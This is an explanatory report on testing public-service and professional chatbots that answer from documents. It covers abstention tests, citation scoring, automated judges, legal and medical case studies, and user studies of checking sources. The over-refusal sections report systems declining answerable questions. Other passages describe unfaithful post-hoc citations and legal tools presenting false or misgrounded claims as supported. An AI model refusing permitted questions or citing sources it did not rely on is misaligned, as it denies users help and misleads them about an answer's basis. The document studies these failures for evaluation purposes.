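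GPT-4o is now an old model, but GovTech's *Responsible AI Benchmark* applies the same method to other models. Newer models don't necessarily abstain better. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft. When the system searched once before answering, correct abstention had no statistically significant link with a model's size or release date. Letting the system search repeatedly reduced correct abstention in 30 of 40 configurations. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also found that larger models and stronger reasoning models were not consistently better at handling unanswerable questions.

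### When the chatbot remembers the right answer

One of Foo and colleagues' sample questions asks which Apollo mission lasted longest. After the software removed the source fact, the model received five facts about other missions and spacecraft and answered "Apollo 17". This answer is correct but counts as a failure because none of the five facts supports it.

This rule makes sense for a public service because a chatbot that answers from memory has no document to cite, so the user can't check the answer. The council can correct its web page when a deadline changes, but it can't correct what the model learned in training. Right and wrong answers from memory also look alike. With no facts supplied, GPT-4o answered 98% of the PolicyBench questions, and three-quarters of its answers were unacceptable. Foo and colleagues had a Gemini model check answers with web search but without the expected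 answers, and it rated 59% of the unacceptable ones as factual.

The objection to these tests is that users may prefer a correct answer from the model's memory to "I don't know". *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) provides some support for this. A model called Qwen3.8 correctly answered 38.7% of 199 questions about scientific papers with no documents. Given five documents from a simple search, it answered only 21.1% correctly, because it declined about half the questions. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) also found that irrelevant documents can make models refuse questions they would otherwise answer correctly.

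Those refusals also prevented mistakes. In Fischer and colleagues' test, the model with documents gave 35 fewer right answers but about 56 fewer wrong ones. In PolicyBench, with the five closest facts supplied, changing the instructions from basic to conservative removed 16 acceptable answers and 52 unacceptable ones. Both changes are worthwhile if a wrong answer harms the user at least as much as a right one helps. That is probably true for a question about a benefit deadline, but may not be for a casual question about space travel.

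Testers can count right and wrong answers separately, which gives useful results without settling this argument. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the supporting passages for 400 questions in each of three datasets. On one of them, HotpotQA, a system with conventional search refused 66.0% of the questions and answered 16.0% wrongly and 18.0% correctly. The correct answers could have come from the model's memory or from passages the testers failed to remove.

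### Over-refusal on the same system

A chatbot that replies "I don't know" to everything gets a perfect score on a leave-one-out test. Testers therefore also have to ask it the same questions with the source facts in place and count how many it declines. The PolicyBench results cover only the questions with the facts removed, so they can't show whether the conservative instructions also made GPT-4o decline questions it could have answered from its documents.

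Fischer and colleagues tested their own research assistant with internet access switched off. They asked it 50 questions, first with the 49 source papers in the collection and then with the papers removed. Before each run, they checked that the papers were all present or all absent, as intended. The check matters because an earlier version of the test had left passages from the papers in a second search index, which made it invalid.

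Running on Qwen3.8, the assistant declined 21 of the 50 questions (42%) even with the papers that could answer them available, so its 92% abstention rate without the papers is less impressive than it looks. Of the 27 questions it answered correctly with the papers, it declined 24 without them, answered 2 correctly and got 1 wrong.

Reducing the number of unanswerable questions a chatbot tries to answer can increase the number of answerable ones it refuses. Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, compared several systems on 245 Korean policy reports, running each three times on 90 answerable and 10 unanswerable questions. A plain RAG system refused all 10 unanswerable questions in every run, but it also refused 18 or 19 of the answerable ones. In about half of these over-refusals, the search had found at least some of the relevant evidence, so the strict instruction to decline was probably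 part of the cause.

The researchers' own system, MARO, uses five steps to plan, search, compare drafts, write and check an answer. It never refused a question outright, answerable or not. For 7 to 9 of the 10 unanswerable questions, it acknowledged the gap and then offered related information. Another version searched more widely and could replace a poorly supported draft with a refusal. It refused 8 of the 10 unanswerable questions and 6 to 8 of the 90 answerable ones. Ten questions are too few for precise rates, but the pattern was similar in all three runs.

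Replies that admit a gap and then continue answering are also harder to grade. Khoeurn and colleagues found that their automated judge matched human decisions about whether a reply was a proper refusal in only 45 of 80 cases. A simple rule based on set phrases and reply length matched 67. The near-perfect agreement in PolicyBench may therefore not hold for a chatbot that hedges.

Over-refusal can also begin before the chatbot writes anything. In *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) describe a chatbot they built for Portuguese public services, which first decides whether a question is within its field. It correctly declined 86% of 42 questions outside its field but wrongly declined about 6% of roughly 250 within it. Singapore's voluntary testing guidelines, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*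 (2026), list accuracy within a chatbot's field and its handling of outside topics as separate tests.

### When the user has the missing fact

Sometimes the documents are complete and the missing information is about the user. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks, "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" The law requires two years of continuous service, and this person has worked for fourteen months but hasn't said so. The chatbot should ask how long the person has worked there instead of answering or refusing.

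Baidya tested whether systems could choose correctly between answering, asking for clarification and abstaining. A standard RAG system asked in only 2% of the cases that needed clarification. Adding rules to detect vague questions and weak evidence raised this to 40%, but that version abstained in only 13.3% of the cases where it should have. Baidya then trained a model on examples of all three choices. In a larger test, this model abstained in 58.1% of the cases where it should have.

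The trained model was still weakest at asking clarifying questions. Baidya scored each choice with F1, which is high only when a system makes the choice in most of the cases that need it and rarely in others. The model scored 71.2% for answering, 63.4% for abstaining and 32.6% for asking. It made the right choice in 78.4% of single-question cases but in only 25.6% of longer conversations. Baidya attributes much of this gap to a length limit that cut off earlier parts of the conversation.

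### What the method misses

Leave-one-out testing can't detect errors in the documents. If the council's collection still holds last year's page, the language model will write questions from last year's rules and use them as the expected answers. Abstention doesn't protect users from such errors either. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) edited passages to support wrong answers. Three small models tended to abstain when the evidence was missing, but not when it was misleading.

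The method also misses most omissions, because each expected answer comes from a single fact. The language model might turn the sentence about £6,000 into the question "What is the savings limit?", with the expected answer "£6,000". A chatbot that says "£6,000" when the page is in place will match the expected answer, even if it leaves out the exception for people over 66. The PolicyBench judge has instructions to reject answers that lack an eligibility condition, but it can only compare them with the expected answer, which also lacks the exception.

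Real users also word their questions differently. A question written from a fact tends to reuse the fact's wording and include every necessary detail, as in "What savings limit applies to applicants over 66?" A real applicant might type "got 9 grand put by, any point applying?" and leave out their age. The search may find the right fact for the first question and miss it for the second. Foo and colleagues suggest making the questions more realistic by having the language model write as different kinds of people.

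Branco and colleagues added everyday background to their questions to test one change of wording. One question described someone finding old objects on a walk, then asked how to report an archaeological discovery. On a scale from 0 to 5, their chatbot's average score fell from 4.14 to 3.97, while the average for the Portuguese government's existing chatbot barely changed, from 4.02 to 4.01. A language model drafted the longer questions and people edited them, so they still contained the core question in clear, complete sentences.

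## Expert grading of answers and citations

Leave-one-out tests check whether a chatbot abstains when its documents don't contain the answer. When they do, an expert such as a benefits adviser, doctor or lawyer can judge the chatbot's answer and check whether its citations support it by reading it beside the pages it cites. Graders often split the answer into claims and check each one, because a single mark for the whole answer wouldn't show which part was wrong.

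### Scoring claims and citations

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two scores for this kind of checking. Graders split each answer into sentences and set aside any that made no claim about the outside world, such as a question to the user. All the remaining sentences needed a source, even if they seemed obvious. A sentence passed if a reader could fairly put "according to the cited pages" in front of it.

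One sentence can contain several claims. "People over 66 face no savings limit and must apply by 31 March" contains two, and a page might support only one. Some newer methods therefore break sentences into single facts. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) used a language model for this, and it generally found two or three more facts in a text than people did.

The two scores are:

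citation recall = supported claims ÷ all claims

citation precision = supporting citations ÷ all citations

Suppose a 70-year-old with £9,000 asks the council's chatbot whether to apply for help with heating bills, and the answer makes four claims with five citations.

| Claim | Cited page | Does the page support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| People over 66 face no savings limit | Heating bills | Yes |
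| Applications close on 31 March | Heating bills | Yes |
| Applications close on 31 March | Housing grants | No |
| The council pays the energy supplier | Heating bills | Yes |
| Payment arrives within two weeks | Heating bills | No |

Three of the four claims have support, so citation recall is 0.75. Three of the five citations support their claims, so citation precision is 0.6. The stray link to housing grants lowers only precision, because the closing date still has a good source. The invented payment time lowers both scores. If the chatbot had made that claim without a citation, recall would still be 0.75, but precision would rise to 0.75. A team that reports only precision can therefore improve its score by removing the citations from unsupported claims and keeping the claims.

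Sometimes two pages each support part of a claim. Liu and colleagues count both citations as supporting if the pages together cover the whole claim and neither does so alone. If part of the claim still has no source, neither citation counts. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, give half a point for partial support instead. To save money, they also graded only the first citation of each sentence, which would miss the link to housing grants in the council's answer.

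Liu and colleagues applied their scores to four commercial search engines in 2023, with 1,450 questions for each. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. Those products are long out of date, but another finding is more lasting. The answers people rated as more useful tended to have less accurate citations, so users' ratings are a poor substitute for checking the sources. The researchers suspect this happened because some systems copied closely from their sources, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant.

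### A perfect score for a misleading answer

Suppose the chatbot instead tells the 70-year-old: "Help is open to people with savings below £6,000. Applications close on 31 March. The council pays the money to your energy supplier." Each sentence links to the page on heating bills, which supports all three. Citation recall and citation precision are both 3 out of 3. But the answer leaves out the exception for people over 66, so the person probably won't apply.

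Neither formula can detect the omission, because both are calculated only from what the chatbot wrote. To find it, a grader needs a list of what the answer should have contained. For this question, an expert would put the exception at the top of that list.

A reference answer helps only if the grader matches the chatbot's claims to the facts in it. Majithia and colleagues instead calculate recall by dividing the number of supported claims by the number of facts in the reference answer, with a maximum of 1. Suppose the reference contains the £6,000 limit, the exception and the closing date. A chatbot could write that there is a savings limit, that the limit is £6,000 and that applications close on 31 March. These three supported claims would earn a score of 1, even though the exception is missing. An expert checking each fact would give the answer 2 out of 3.

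### Whether the model used the page it cites

A citation can support a claim even if the model never relied on the cited page. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) explains that a model that already knows the answer can write it first, then look through the retrieved passages for one that fits and cite it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the model relied on the cited document. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were not faithful.

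A model that answers from memory rather than from the page it cites may go on giving the old figure after the council changes the page. Until then, the difference may not matter to someone checking a single answer, because the page still confirms the claim.

Testers can look for this problem by changing the figure in a private copy of the page and asking the question again. If the chatbot still answers "£6,000" when the retrieved passage gives £7,000, it is not taking the figure from the page. Citation recall and precision can't reveal this in advance, because they compare the answer only with the current page.

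### Where automated judges agree with experts

Checking citations by hand is slow. In Thakur and colleagues' study, people made almost 11,000 checks, and each one meant reading a sentence and a passage of typically 500 to 1,000 characters. An automated judge can do the same work far more cheaply if its verdicts are close enough to an expert's.

Simple agreement can make a judge look better than it is. If two graders each pass 90% of answers at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

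κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human graders on answers from 45 systems to 36 questions taken from Bing search logs. Graders rated the support for each sentence as full, partial or none. When people graded from scratch, GPT-4o gave the same label 56% of the time. Agreement rose to 72% when people saw GPT-4o's label first, but some of them may have just accepted it. GPT-4o was also more lenient than people grading from scratch, finding no support for 18% of the sentences compared with their 35%.

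GPT-4o was better at comparing systems than at grading single sentences. Its ranking of the 45 systems had a correlation above 0.79 with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order. When another person regraded 537 of the sentences, the new labels agreed more with GPT-4o's (kappa 0.27) than with the original human graders' (0.07). Both kappas are low, so the human labels were an unreliable standard.

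*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) used a newer judge, GPT-5.4, to grade a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy. On a scale from 0 to 2, the judge's average groundedness score was 1.667 and the human average was 1.632, but kappa was only 0.400, so the similar averages hid many disagreements about individual answers. For correctness, the judge was clearly more generous, averaging 1.442 against the humans' 1.240, and kappa fell to 0.144. Kappa can be low partly because most answers get the same mark, but that would not explain the judge's higher average.

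Judges seem to do better when they can compare an answer with an expert-approved one. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), a judge with reference answers agreed with medical experts, with a kappa of 0.649.

Omissions are much harder for language-model judges to detect. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three language models as judges of whether medical answers left out something a patient needed for safety. They measured the probability that a judge would score a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. It ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where guessing would give 0.5. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have needed to read at least 90% of all the answers, so the judges would have saved them almost no work.

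The higher scores came from a dataset in which GPT-4.1 had labeled answers as complete or incomplete, using criteria that clinicians had written. In the other dataset, clinicians had marked the omissions in 540 answers themselves, and no judge scored above 0.56. Even when a judge and the clinicians both marked an answer as incomplete, the omissions they identified fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case, a clinician wanted a warning about weights dropping onto a pregnant woman's abdomen, while the judge listed general safety advice and a mention of preeclampsia, a dangerous blood pressure condition, as missing.

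Checking an answer for a specific fact is easier. DeLucia and colleagues note that GPT-4.1 had earlier scored 0.79 out of 1 against clinicians when deciding whether answers met specific criteria. For the council's chatbot, one criterion could be "tells the user that people over 66 face no savings limit".

Experts also disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can do. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found agreement scores of 0.47 to 0.71 between models and physicians on complex tasks such as diagnosis and safety. Physicians agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.57 to 0.73. In law, *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared automated judges with one expert on 30 court documents. Agreement was mostly fair at best, and the sample was too small for reliable scores.

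An automated judge is therefore useful for comparing chatbot versions and for finding answers that contradict their sources. Experts still need to grade a random sample of the same answers, because the judge's average score alone does not show how often the judge is wrong.

### The Stanford study of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues graded every answer by hand in their study of legal research tools because they considered it unsuitable to let AI tools check themselves. They preregistered their 202 questions in March 2024, putting them on public record before running the evaluation. Preregistration stops researchers from picking questions after seeing which ones make a product fail.

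Eighty of the questions covered general legal research, including practice questions for the bar exam. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, such as questions about overturned cases. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote a court opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI, made by LexisNexis, and to two products from Thomson Reuters, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They also tested GPT-4 without access to a legal database.

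Graders first decided whether an answer was correct, incorrect or a refusal. They then checked whether the citations in each correct answer supported its main claims. The researchers illustrate this with a question about whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. An answer that says yes and cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right, is accurate. The same answer is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, and ungrounded if it has no citation.

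The study counts an answer as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded, and as incomplete if it is a refusal or ungrounded. To test the grading rules, another grader independently marked 48 responses and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them (kappa 0.77). This agreement is much higher than that between people in Thakur and colleagues' regrading exercise, so the labels behind the legal results are more reliable.

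| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | More than 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | About 1 in 3 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | More than 1 in 6 |

The three products had hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, all lower than GPT-4's. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had similar rates, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer usable answers. Among complete responses, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's were hallucinated, compared with roughly half of Ask Practical Law AI's. Ask Practical Law AI searches only practical guides written by the company's lawyers, so it often had no suitable source.

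Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. Longer answers contain more claims that could be wrong. If each claim has an independent 3% chance of being false, an answer with ten claims has a 26% chance of containing at least one false claim. So a hallucination in a third of Westlaw's answers does not mean a third of its claims were false. The user still has to find the false claim, and a longer answer takes longer to check.

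The products also failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, often after the search had found relevant documents. Some hallucinations had several causes. The researchers had to infer the causes from the list of retrieved documents because they couldn't see exactly which text reached the model.

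Some of the errors would be hard to spot without legal training. Lexis+ AI presented a rule on vehicle searches as current law and cited the case that had overturned it. Westlaw's answer was that a court had recognized players' ownership of what they made in an online game, but the cited passage only described an announcement by the company that ran the game. Both links led to real and relevant court decisions.

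### The companies' objections

Magesh and colleagues point out in their preprint that LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". When the study appeared in May 2024, both companies objected, and LawNext, a legal technology news site, reported their arguments.

Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study covered only Ask Practical Law AI, which the company said was not intended for researching cases and statutes. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that they had asked three times for access to the Westlaw product without getting it. Thomson Reuters then provided access, and the researchers added the results. The objection was reasonable, since Westlaw gave more than twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, though it also hallucinated nearly twice as often.

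LexisNexis said that its own analysis showed a much lower rate and that the researchers had used a broad definition of hallucination. Its promise applied to linked citations, which let users open the source. Magesh and colleagues reply that under such a narrow definition, a product could answer every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* and still count as free of hallucinations. Their broader definition is more useful to lawyers, who need a cited case to exist and to support their argument.

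LexisNexis also said it had released an improved version in late April 2024, after the tests. The researchers acknowledge that this limits what the results show about later products. Thomson Reuters, too, reported a lower rate in its internal tests, but outsiders can't check that figure without seeing the questions and the grading.

The study's rates are out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study came before LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and a version of Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel released that August. It also describes an April 2026 ruling in which a US appeals court criticized a lawyer over briefs prepared with CoCounsel. The briefs cited real legal authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The case shows that citation errors can still get past a law office and into court, though one case can't show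 how often the newer product fails.

### The diabetes chatbot study

A much smaller study, *The Effectiveness of a Custom AI Chatbot for Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (Kelly, 2025), had better results. Its chatbot used GPT-4o mini and three documents: a booklet for patients and two guides for health professionals. The chatbot was instructed to name the document, section and page behind each answer. If it found nothing relevant, it could answer from general knowledge, with a warning that the information might not be clinically valid.

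A specialist took 70 questions from an earlier study and kept the 44 most relevant to patients in Ireland. Two endocrinologists, who specialize in conditions such as diabetes, agreed on a grade for each answer. A researcher then checked the citations.

| Source of the answer | Answers | Fully appropriate | Partly appropriate | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited documents | 32 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
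| General knowledge | 12 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The researcher found the cited information in the documents every time, although two citations gave the wrong page or section. Answers with sources did much better than those without, but this may be partly because the documents covered easier questions.

The two answers with sources that were graded partly appropriate both had correct citations. One, on whether type 2 diabetes can cause weight loss, reported the documents accurately but did not make clear enough that unplanned weight loss can be a warning sign. The other confused two dangerous complications because the model misread a phrase in brackets in the guide. Doctors were needed to see what a patient might misunderstand, because checking that the cited page existed and covered the subject would not have revealed either problem.

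The doctors also accepted an answer about how often to see a doctor, noting that it was appropriate when the document was written. Two of the three documents dated from 2017 and the other from 2016. Graders need to decide in advance whether to compare answers with the documents or with current practice, because the same answer can be right by one standard and wrong by the other if a document is outdated.

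The 94% rate for answers with sources is not comparable with Lexis+ AI's 65%. Kelly's chatbot answered common patient questions from three documents, while the legal products were tested on deliberately difficult questions and searched far larger collections. The grading also differed. Magesh and colleagues accepted partial answers, so they might well have passed the chatbot's answer about weight loss.

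The sample is also small. With 30 successes in 32 answers, the true success rate for similar questions could plausibly be between about 80% and 98%. In another test, the endocrinologists played a newly diagnosed patient, and all the answers to their 16 questions were appropriate. But that was a single conversation led by specialists, who know which questions to ask and how to phrase them.

### CitizenQuery-UK

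Majithia and colleagues' benchmark, CitizenQuery-UK, contains 22,066 question-and-answer pairs about British government services. A language model wrote them from 2,781 pages of the government's website, GOV.UK. It imitated the style of questions on public forums such as Reddit and wrote for invented people of different ages, incomes and levels of education. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs.

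The researchers tested 11 models without giving them documents or web search. The results therefore show what the models had learned about government services in training, and can't be compared with the accuracy scores of GOV.UK Chat, which searches the GOV.UK website before answering. Seven models answered 7,355 of the questions, and the four ChatGPT models answered a sample of 500 because the researchers had limited access to them.

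A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each answer into claims and checked them against the reference answer. The researchers did not use the full web page because government pages contain many conditions, and the model would have to determine which ones applied to the person asking. Using only the reference answer makes grading simpler, but the model can't detect a missing exception if the reference answer omits it too.

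Each answer's score combined the share of its claims that the reference supported with the version of recall that compares the number of supported claims to the number of facts in the reference. Without examples to follow, the models had average scores from 0.75 to 0.87 out of 1. Every model's median, or middle, score was higher than its average. ChatGPT 5.2, for example, had a median of 0.96 and an average of 0.81, so most of its answers scored very well, but a minority scored very badly, which matters more than the average to someone applying for a benefit.

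The Open Data Institute, which led the research, gives examples of bad answers. Llama 3.1 8B said that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order, advice that could lead a parent to spend money unnecessarily. Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that a maternity grant was available in Scotland, where it is not. It also gave a small charity a tax deadline without asking about the charity's legal form, which determines both the deadline and the tax return required.

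The models declined at most 1.4% of questions when given no examples and 1.6% when given examples. Their answers were much longer than the reference answers, and Claude 4.5 Haiku made about 17 more claims per answer than its references contained. It still had the highest average score, 0.87, which is possible only if the judge found support for at least 77% of its claims on average. Such short references seem unlikely to support so many claims unless the answers repeated themselves or the judge was too lenient. The researchers did see repetition, and they report only minor differences between the judge and people in a sample of 100 outputs. Still, the scores are more reliable for comparing models than for estimating how often a model is right. Even the comparison has a weakness, because the judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was also one of the models tested and may have favoured its own answers.

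### How many questions are enough

Suppose a chatbot fails on a share p of its users' questions, and testers try n questions drawn at random from the same source. The probability that they see no failure at all is:

(1 − p)^n

If a failure affects one question in 1,000, testers who ask 500 questions have about a 61% chance of missing it (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61). They would need to ask about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A service that answers 10,000 questions a day would produce about ten such failures every day.

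The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when tests find no failures. For 300 random tests, solving (1 − p)^300 = 0.05 gives a p of about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same limit and is easier to remember.

Kelly found no citation to a document that lacked the information, but only 32 answers had citations. Even if those were a random sample, up to 9% of citations could be wrong in this way. The simulated consultation had 16 appropriate answers, so by the same calculation its failure rate could be as high as 17%.

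These calculations also assume that graders notice every failure. If they notice only half, a failure that affects one question in 1,000 is as hard to detect as one that affects one in 2,000. The chance that 500 tests miss it rises from 61% to 78%, and finding no failures in 300 tests puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 2% instead of 1%. This is a serious problem for omissions, which automated judges often overlook. Adding thousands of automatically graded questions helps little if the judge can't recognize the failure.

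The most important assumption is that the test questions are a random sample of real questions. If none come from people over 66, the test won't reveal that the chatbot omits the exception to the savings limit, however many questions it includes. The proportion from each group matters even when every group is represented. Suppose the chatbot fails on 20% of questions from people over 66 and on 2% of the rest. A test set with equal numbers of questions from each group would show a failure rate of 11%. If people over 66 ask only a tenth of the real questions, the chatbot will fail on 3.8% of questions in actual use.

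None of the three evaluations above used such a sample. Magesh and colleagues say their rates do not estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations, because they chose difficult questions to test the companies' claims and only the companies know what lawyers ask. In CitizenQuery-UK, the number of questions on each subject depends on how many pages GOV.UK has about it. A rarely visited page can therefore count as much as one that thousands of people need, and a total of 22,066 questions does not correct the imbalance.

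Before launch, a council could sample questions from its phone line, emails and website searches. After launch, it could draw from the chatbot's own logs, with personal details removed. It can test more questions from small groups at high risk, as long as it weights the results by each group's share of real use. It should also sample whole conversations at random, since ten questions from one person are less informative than one question from each of ten people. It needs new samples when the rules change or winter brings different problems, because the old questions no longer represent what people ask.

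## Experiments on whether people check the cited sources

Experts who grade citations open every cited page as part of their job, but ordinary users choose whether to open a link, and citations protect them from errors only if they do. The AISafety.info chatbot answers questions about AI safety from a collection of books, research papers and blog posts. At launch, its makers warned that it might give inaccurate information despite citing references, and described links to the sources, which users can check, as one defence against misinformation.

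Users can catch a chatbot's error by checking its citation only if the chatbot shows a source, they open it, and the page contains something that reveals the error. If the council's chatbot wrongly tells a 70-year-old that the £6,000 limit applies, they can find the mistake by reading the current page on heating bills, but not by reading an old copy that gives the same wrong answer.

If users open the source for 10% of wrong answers, and the page reveals the error in half of those cases, users can catch at most 5% of the errors by checking citations, and fewer if they overlook some of what the page reveals.

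### How often people open the sources

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, put 30 questions to nine general-purpose chatbots in July 2025 and collected 1,517 references. One researcher scored each reference from 1 to 4 for how current, relevant, authoritative, accurate and objective it was, then agreed on the final scores with a second researcher. References that did not exist or would not open got the lowest score for accuracy and relevance.

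Average accuracy ranged from 2.27 for Qwen's references to 3.25 for ChatGPT's. But Qwen's references had the second-highest score for authority, so a reader who judged them by their publisher would have overrated them. The audit assessed the quality of the references but not whether they supported the chatbots' claims.

The researchers then asked 12 undergraduates to use all nine chatbots and judge the accuracy of the answers. They gave no instructions about references and recorded how often the students hovered over or clicked on them. The highest rates were only about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking, both for ChatGPT. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with chatbots whose references had scored badly.

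Twelve students are a small sample, and they may have felt able to judge some answers on their own, such as the one on why leaves change colour in autumn. Mouse position is also an imperfect guide to what someone reads. But the students were told to judge accuracy, unlike ordinary users, so checking could be even rarer in everyday use.

People report checking sources more often than they do in experiments. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used chatbots at least once a month. Only 39 said they never verified answers, and 14 said they always did. These reports are compatible with the experiments, because someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully report checking sometimes. In separate interviews with eight users, one said they would click on a source, but probably not when in a rush, because checking would mean extra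 work.

### Random citations and trust

A citation can affect people who never open it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (AAAI conference on AI, 2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested this with 303 people recruited online. Each person asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to at most three sentences.

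The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one or five. Some participants got valid citations, which were the top Google results for the answer's text. Others got links chosen at random from those for earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the Moon could come with a link about office software.

People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, but they trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. Including five citations instead of one did not measurably increase trust.

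Participants could check a citation by hovering over its number, which displayed the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.8%. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked a citation in at least one answer, and those 83 did so for an average of 2.3 of their ten answers.

When people checked random citations, their trust in the answer averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations. The difference was not statistically significant, so there was no sign that people who checked random citations had extra trust in the answers. Participants chose which answers to check, so this comparison can't prove that checking removed the extra trust. Ding and colleagues had predicted that people who already doubted an answer would be more likely to check it, and their results also fit that explanation.

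The experiment also made bad citations unusually easy to recognize. A reader can tell from the web address alone that a link about the Moon leads to a software company, but would have to read a council's page on housing grants to find that it doesn't give the savings limit for heating bills. Even some of the valid citations may not have supported their answers, since they were just search results.

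### When the evidence is open and the error is marked

Two experiments from November 2026 had a more encouraging result. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) studied claims about visitors to an online shop, such as the percentage who put an item in their basket. Each citation opened a panel showing how the chatbot had selected the data and calculated the figure, rather than leading to a document.

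Each experiment had 90 participants in three equal groups. One group saw only the claims, another also saw the computer code behind them, and the third saw the citation panels. Everyone rated the accuracy of ten claims from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). All the claims were correct in the first experiment, but four were wrong in the second.

| Average rating | No explanation | Code | Citation panel |
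|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, correct claims | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| Second experiment, correct claims | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Second experiment, wrong claims | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

People who saw citation panels rated correct claims higher and wrong claims much lower than people who saw no explanation. Ding and colleagues had previously found that citations could raise trust whether or not they were relevant.

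The design probably accounts for much of this difference. The panel was already open beside each claim, so participants did not have to decide whether to check. In the second experiment, red highlighting marked both the wrong figure and the conflicting data in the panel, so participants only had to believe the warning, not find the error. The warnings were always right because the researchers had planted the errors. A live chatbot would have to detect its own errors before it could highlight them. The experiments did not test panels with unmarked errors.

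The group with code was more like someone who has opened a long web page, with the evidence in front of them but nothing pointing to the error. They rated wrong claims at 0.03 on average, almost exactly neutral. Sixteen of the 30 had no coding experience or described themselves as beginners. This group rated the chatbot's overall reliability at 1.80, compared with 0.77 in the group with panels, although both groups had seen the same four errors.

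One of the errors resembled an omission. The claim was that email brought in 45% of visits from people aged 45 to 70, but the calculation left out the age filter and covered everyone. Without red highlighting, a reader would have had to notice that the filter was missing.

Law and colleagues note that they measured ratings rather than decisions, and that someone who recognizes a wrong claim may not know how to correct it. They also cite an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues that used ordinary web sources for factual questions. Clickable sources made people more likely to rely on correct answers and less likely to rely on wrong ones, especially when highlighting showed inconsistencies. Because links can help some people, it is important to know who uses them.

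### Who decides to verify

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot's answer to each. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, follow its links, press a button for a web search or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the address of every page they opened.

Most participants behaved consistently across the six questions, with 82 opening at least one page that was not an AI tool for every question and 63 never doing so. The other 54 did so for only some questions. People who generally trusted chatbots were less likely to open such pages, and people who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were more likely to. Whether the chatbot's answer was wrong made no detectable difference.

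The chatbot's links accounted for only 1% of the non-AI pages that participants visited. People who wanted to verify an answer mostly went elsewhere, helped by the search button on the page. A service that counts only clicks on its citations would have missed nearly all of this checking. The other studies recorded only hovers and clicks on the references, so their low rates have the same limitation.

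Opening more web pages did not make participants more accurate. Those who tended to consult additional AI tools got more answers right, though other differences between participants might explain this. The researchers had deliberately written questions on which online sources disagree. One asked which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The answer is Colombia, but the chatbot sometimes said Venezuela. A Wikipedia list also puts Venezuela ahead, so someone who opened it to check the chatbot's answer would have found support for the error.

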